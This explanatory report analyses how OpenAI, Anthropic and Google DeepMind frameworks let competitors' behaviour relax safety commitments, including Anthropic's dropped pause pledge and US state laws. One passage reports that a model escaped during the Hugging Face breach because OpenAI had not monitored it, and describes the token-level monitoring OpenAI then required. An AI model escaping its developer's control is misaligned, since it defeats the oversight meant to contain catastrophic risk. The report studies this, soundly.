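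OpenAI must stay more protective than the competitor, but it could still lower its safeguards close to the competitor's level. Suppose the competitor's model blocks 80% of attempts to get help with a weapon and OpenAI's blocks 99%. If OpenAI lowers its figure to 85%, it is still the more protective of the two. But if the models fail independently, someone who tries both will get past at least one of them 32% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.85), up from about 21% (1 − 0.8 × 0.99). If OpenAI's model fails only on requests that the competitor's model would also answer, the success rate is 20% before and after. OpenAI would therefore need to know how much the failures overlap before it could show that overall risk had not risen.

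The framework also takes competitors into account less conspicuously, because the safety group considers the existing risk from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI has to acknowledge a change only when it adjusts its requirements, so a competitor's careless release could influence an ordinary decision without a separate announcement. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases.

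Fortune (2025) named Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, as a critic of the provision on competitors. The online forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected more broadly that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". If the requirements are loose enough, OpenAI can lower its standards without using the provision.

In 2026, however, OpenAI made its requirements stricter. In August it announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was responding to the Hugging Face breach and the cybersecurity abilities of its coming Astra model, neither of which involved a competitor's progress. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. It now requires automated monitoring during reinforcement learning for every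 model at least as capable as its Sol model. The system checks every token, or fragment of text, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes.

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any model reached the critical level. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra critical for cybersecurity and still linked to the April 2025 announcement, which suggests that the update wasn't ready in time.

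On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for each stage of a model's life. During research, OpenAI keeps models in closed environments. It tests and monitors them when its own staff use them, and adds protections against misuse when it releases them. According to Mills, OpenAI has said that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. OpenAI has an interest in describing itself as careful, but its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra makes the claim more credible.

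### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 of its safety policy, which Anthropic (2026) announced on February 24, dropped that commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

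Anthropic says it eased its safety restrictions because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

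This is the clearest case of a developer loosening a written safety commitment because of competition. But it doesn't show a response to an existing shortfall, since Anthropic wrote in the July version of the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The company was preparing for a future in which caution would put it behind its rivals. Mishina and colleagues suggested a similar motive for successful firms that break the law.

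Two of Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay depend on competitors, and both concern models that could fully automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If competitors have such models, or soon will, and there is strong evidence that all of them are containing the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

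Suppose Anthropic builds such a model in March and expects its nearest competitor to need until December. It must hold the model back until it can make the safety argument. In June, it learns that the competitor will be ready in August. Anthropic is still ahead, but if it no longer considers its lead significant, the first commitment lapses. The second commitment doesn't apply either if even this one competitor has weak protections or keeps them too secret for Anthropic to judge.

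The commitment that depends on a lead closely resembles what models of rational racing predict, in which a leader plays safe only while its lead is secure. It also lapses before Anthropic falls behind, so a researcher who looked for relaxation only among laggards would miss it. Anthropic clarified in April that it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but that is much weaker than a commitment to pause.

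Later versions both added to and reduced this oversight. In April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic alongside its board, gained the power to request outside reviews of risk reports. In July, Anthropic narrowed its promise to share the full reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, citing its growth and the need to protect sensitive information.

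### Did Anthropic break its word?

Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought its safety policy was binding, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the policy change. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One critic replied that it was more than an impression, because employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

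If the critic is right, competitors now have less reason to believe the next promise to pause, and such a promise is useful to them only if they believe it. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms that would both prefer to stop can keep racing because neither trusts the other.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* warns of a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which then encourages companies to loosen them further. Anthropic argues instead that promising to match careful competitors may help prevent a race to the bottom, if those competitors also make their safety work visible. But Anthropic admits in its policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether its commitments apply, which weakens that argument.

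Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that the old policy was never very protective. She argues in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current systems. She describes the change as dropping a "veneer of safety".

The best reply to the critics is that Anthropic gave up a promise about future models but did not weaken its current protections. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, whose writers initially reacted rather negatively, makes this point and notes that the new policy added risk reports and published safety goals. Six weeks after the change, Anthropic also withheld Mythos Preview from the public, although nothing in the new policy shows that it would do the same if it were behind a rival.

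The criticism grew in November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories objected to Anthropic warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organizers cited the dropped commitment. Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker all signed. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they may not agree on what Anthropic should do differently.

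### Google DeepMind and the danger that already exists

Under Google DeepMind's policy, competitors' models are one factor in deciding whether it is acceptable to release a model that could be misused, for example to help with weapons or cyberattacks. If another company's public model is equally capable and easier to misuse, Google DeepMind reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. For models that could automate AI research, the policy doesn't list competitors' models among the reasons to accept a release.

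Google DeepMind's policy lets the company accept its own security against theft for some models if it matches the security of similar models elsewhere, whereas OpenAI's provision requires OpenAI to remain more protective than its rivals. If every developer followed a matching rule, they could all keep the same weak security, because none would be worse than the others.

Google DeepMind argues that safety is a "global public good" and that some protections do little for society unless all the relevant companies adopt them. For models that can fully automate AI research, it recommends Level 4 on a security scale from the think tank RAND, but emphasizes that the whole field must adopt it. GovAI reports that Anthropic has also turned Level 4 from a commitment into a recommendation for the industry. The argument has some force, because protecting one company's model does little to stop an attacker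 who can steal a similar model from another. But each company can also use the argument as a reason to wait for the others.

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's safety policy added lower thresholds for some risks, which trigger proportionate protections before a model reaches the most dangerous levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, calls it an improvement but finds the new governance section thin and notes that the policy still relies on the company's own judgment.

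### Has anyone used these provisions?

No company is known to have used one of these provisions to justify weaker safeguards. The lack of known cases is strongest as evidence about OpenAI, which would have to acknowledge the change publicly, and weakest for Google DeepMind, which could give weight to a competitor's model in an internal review without outsiders finding out.

If Anthropic relied on competitors' risks in its argument, it would have to explain this in a risk report. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the August report has a section on the benefits of operating as a frontier AI company. This section doesn't show that Anthropic relied on competitors' risks, because every report must explain whether the benefits justify the dangers.

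### What the law requires regardless of competitors

Three US states have passed laws whose main duties do not depend on what a competitor does. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe these requirements:

| State | In force | Requirements for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
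| New York | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal obligations, while its separate Preparedness Framework can go beyond them. OpenAI could therefore relax its voluntary safeguards after a competitor's release, but it would still have to meet the legal requirements.

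These requirements mostly make a company's practices visible. A developer could comply with every requirement in the table and still publish a framework that allows weaker safeguards when a competitor is careless. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which OpenAI earns in about ten minutes at its autumn 2026 revenue rate. Independent audits may be a stronger deterrent, since an auditor could discover that a company had quietly lowered its standards.

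The companies say they want rules that would also bind their competitors. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by developers and for government measures that change their incentives, so that safety keeps pace with what models can do. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. If this were a legal requirement, it would apply to every developer, whether ahead or behind, and a company could no longer justify skipping the work because a competitor had.
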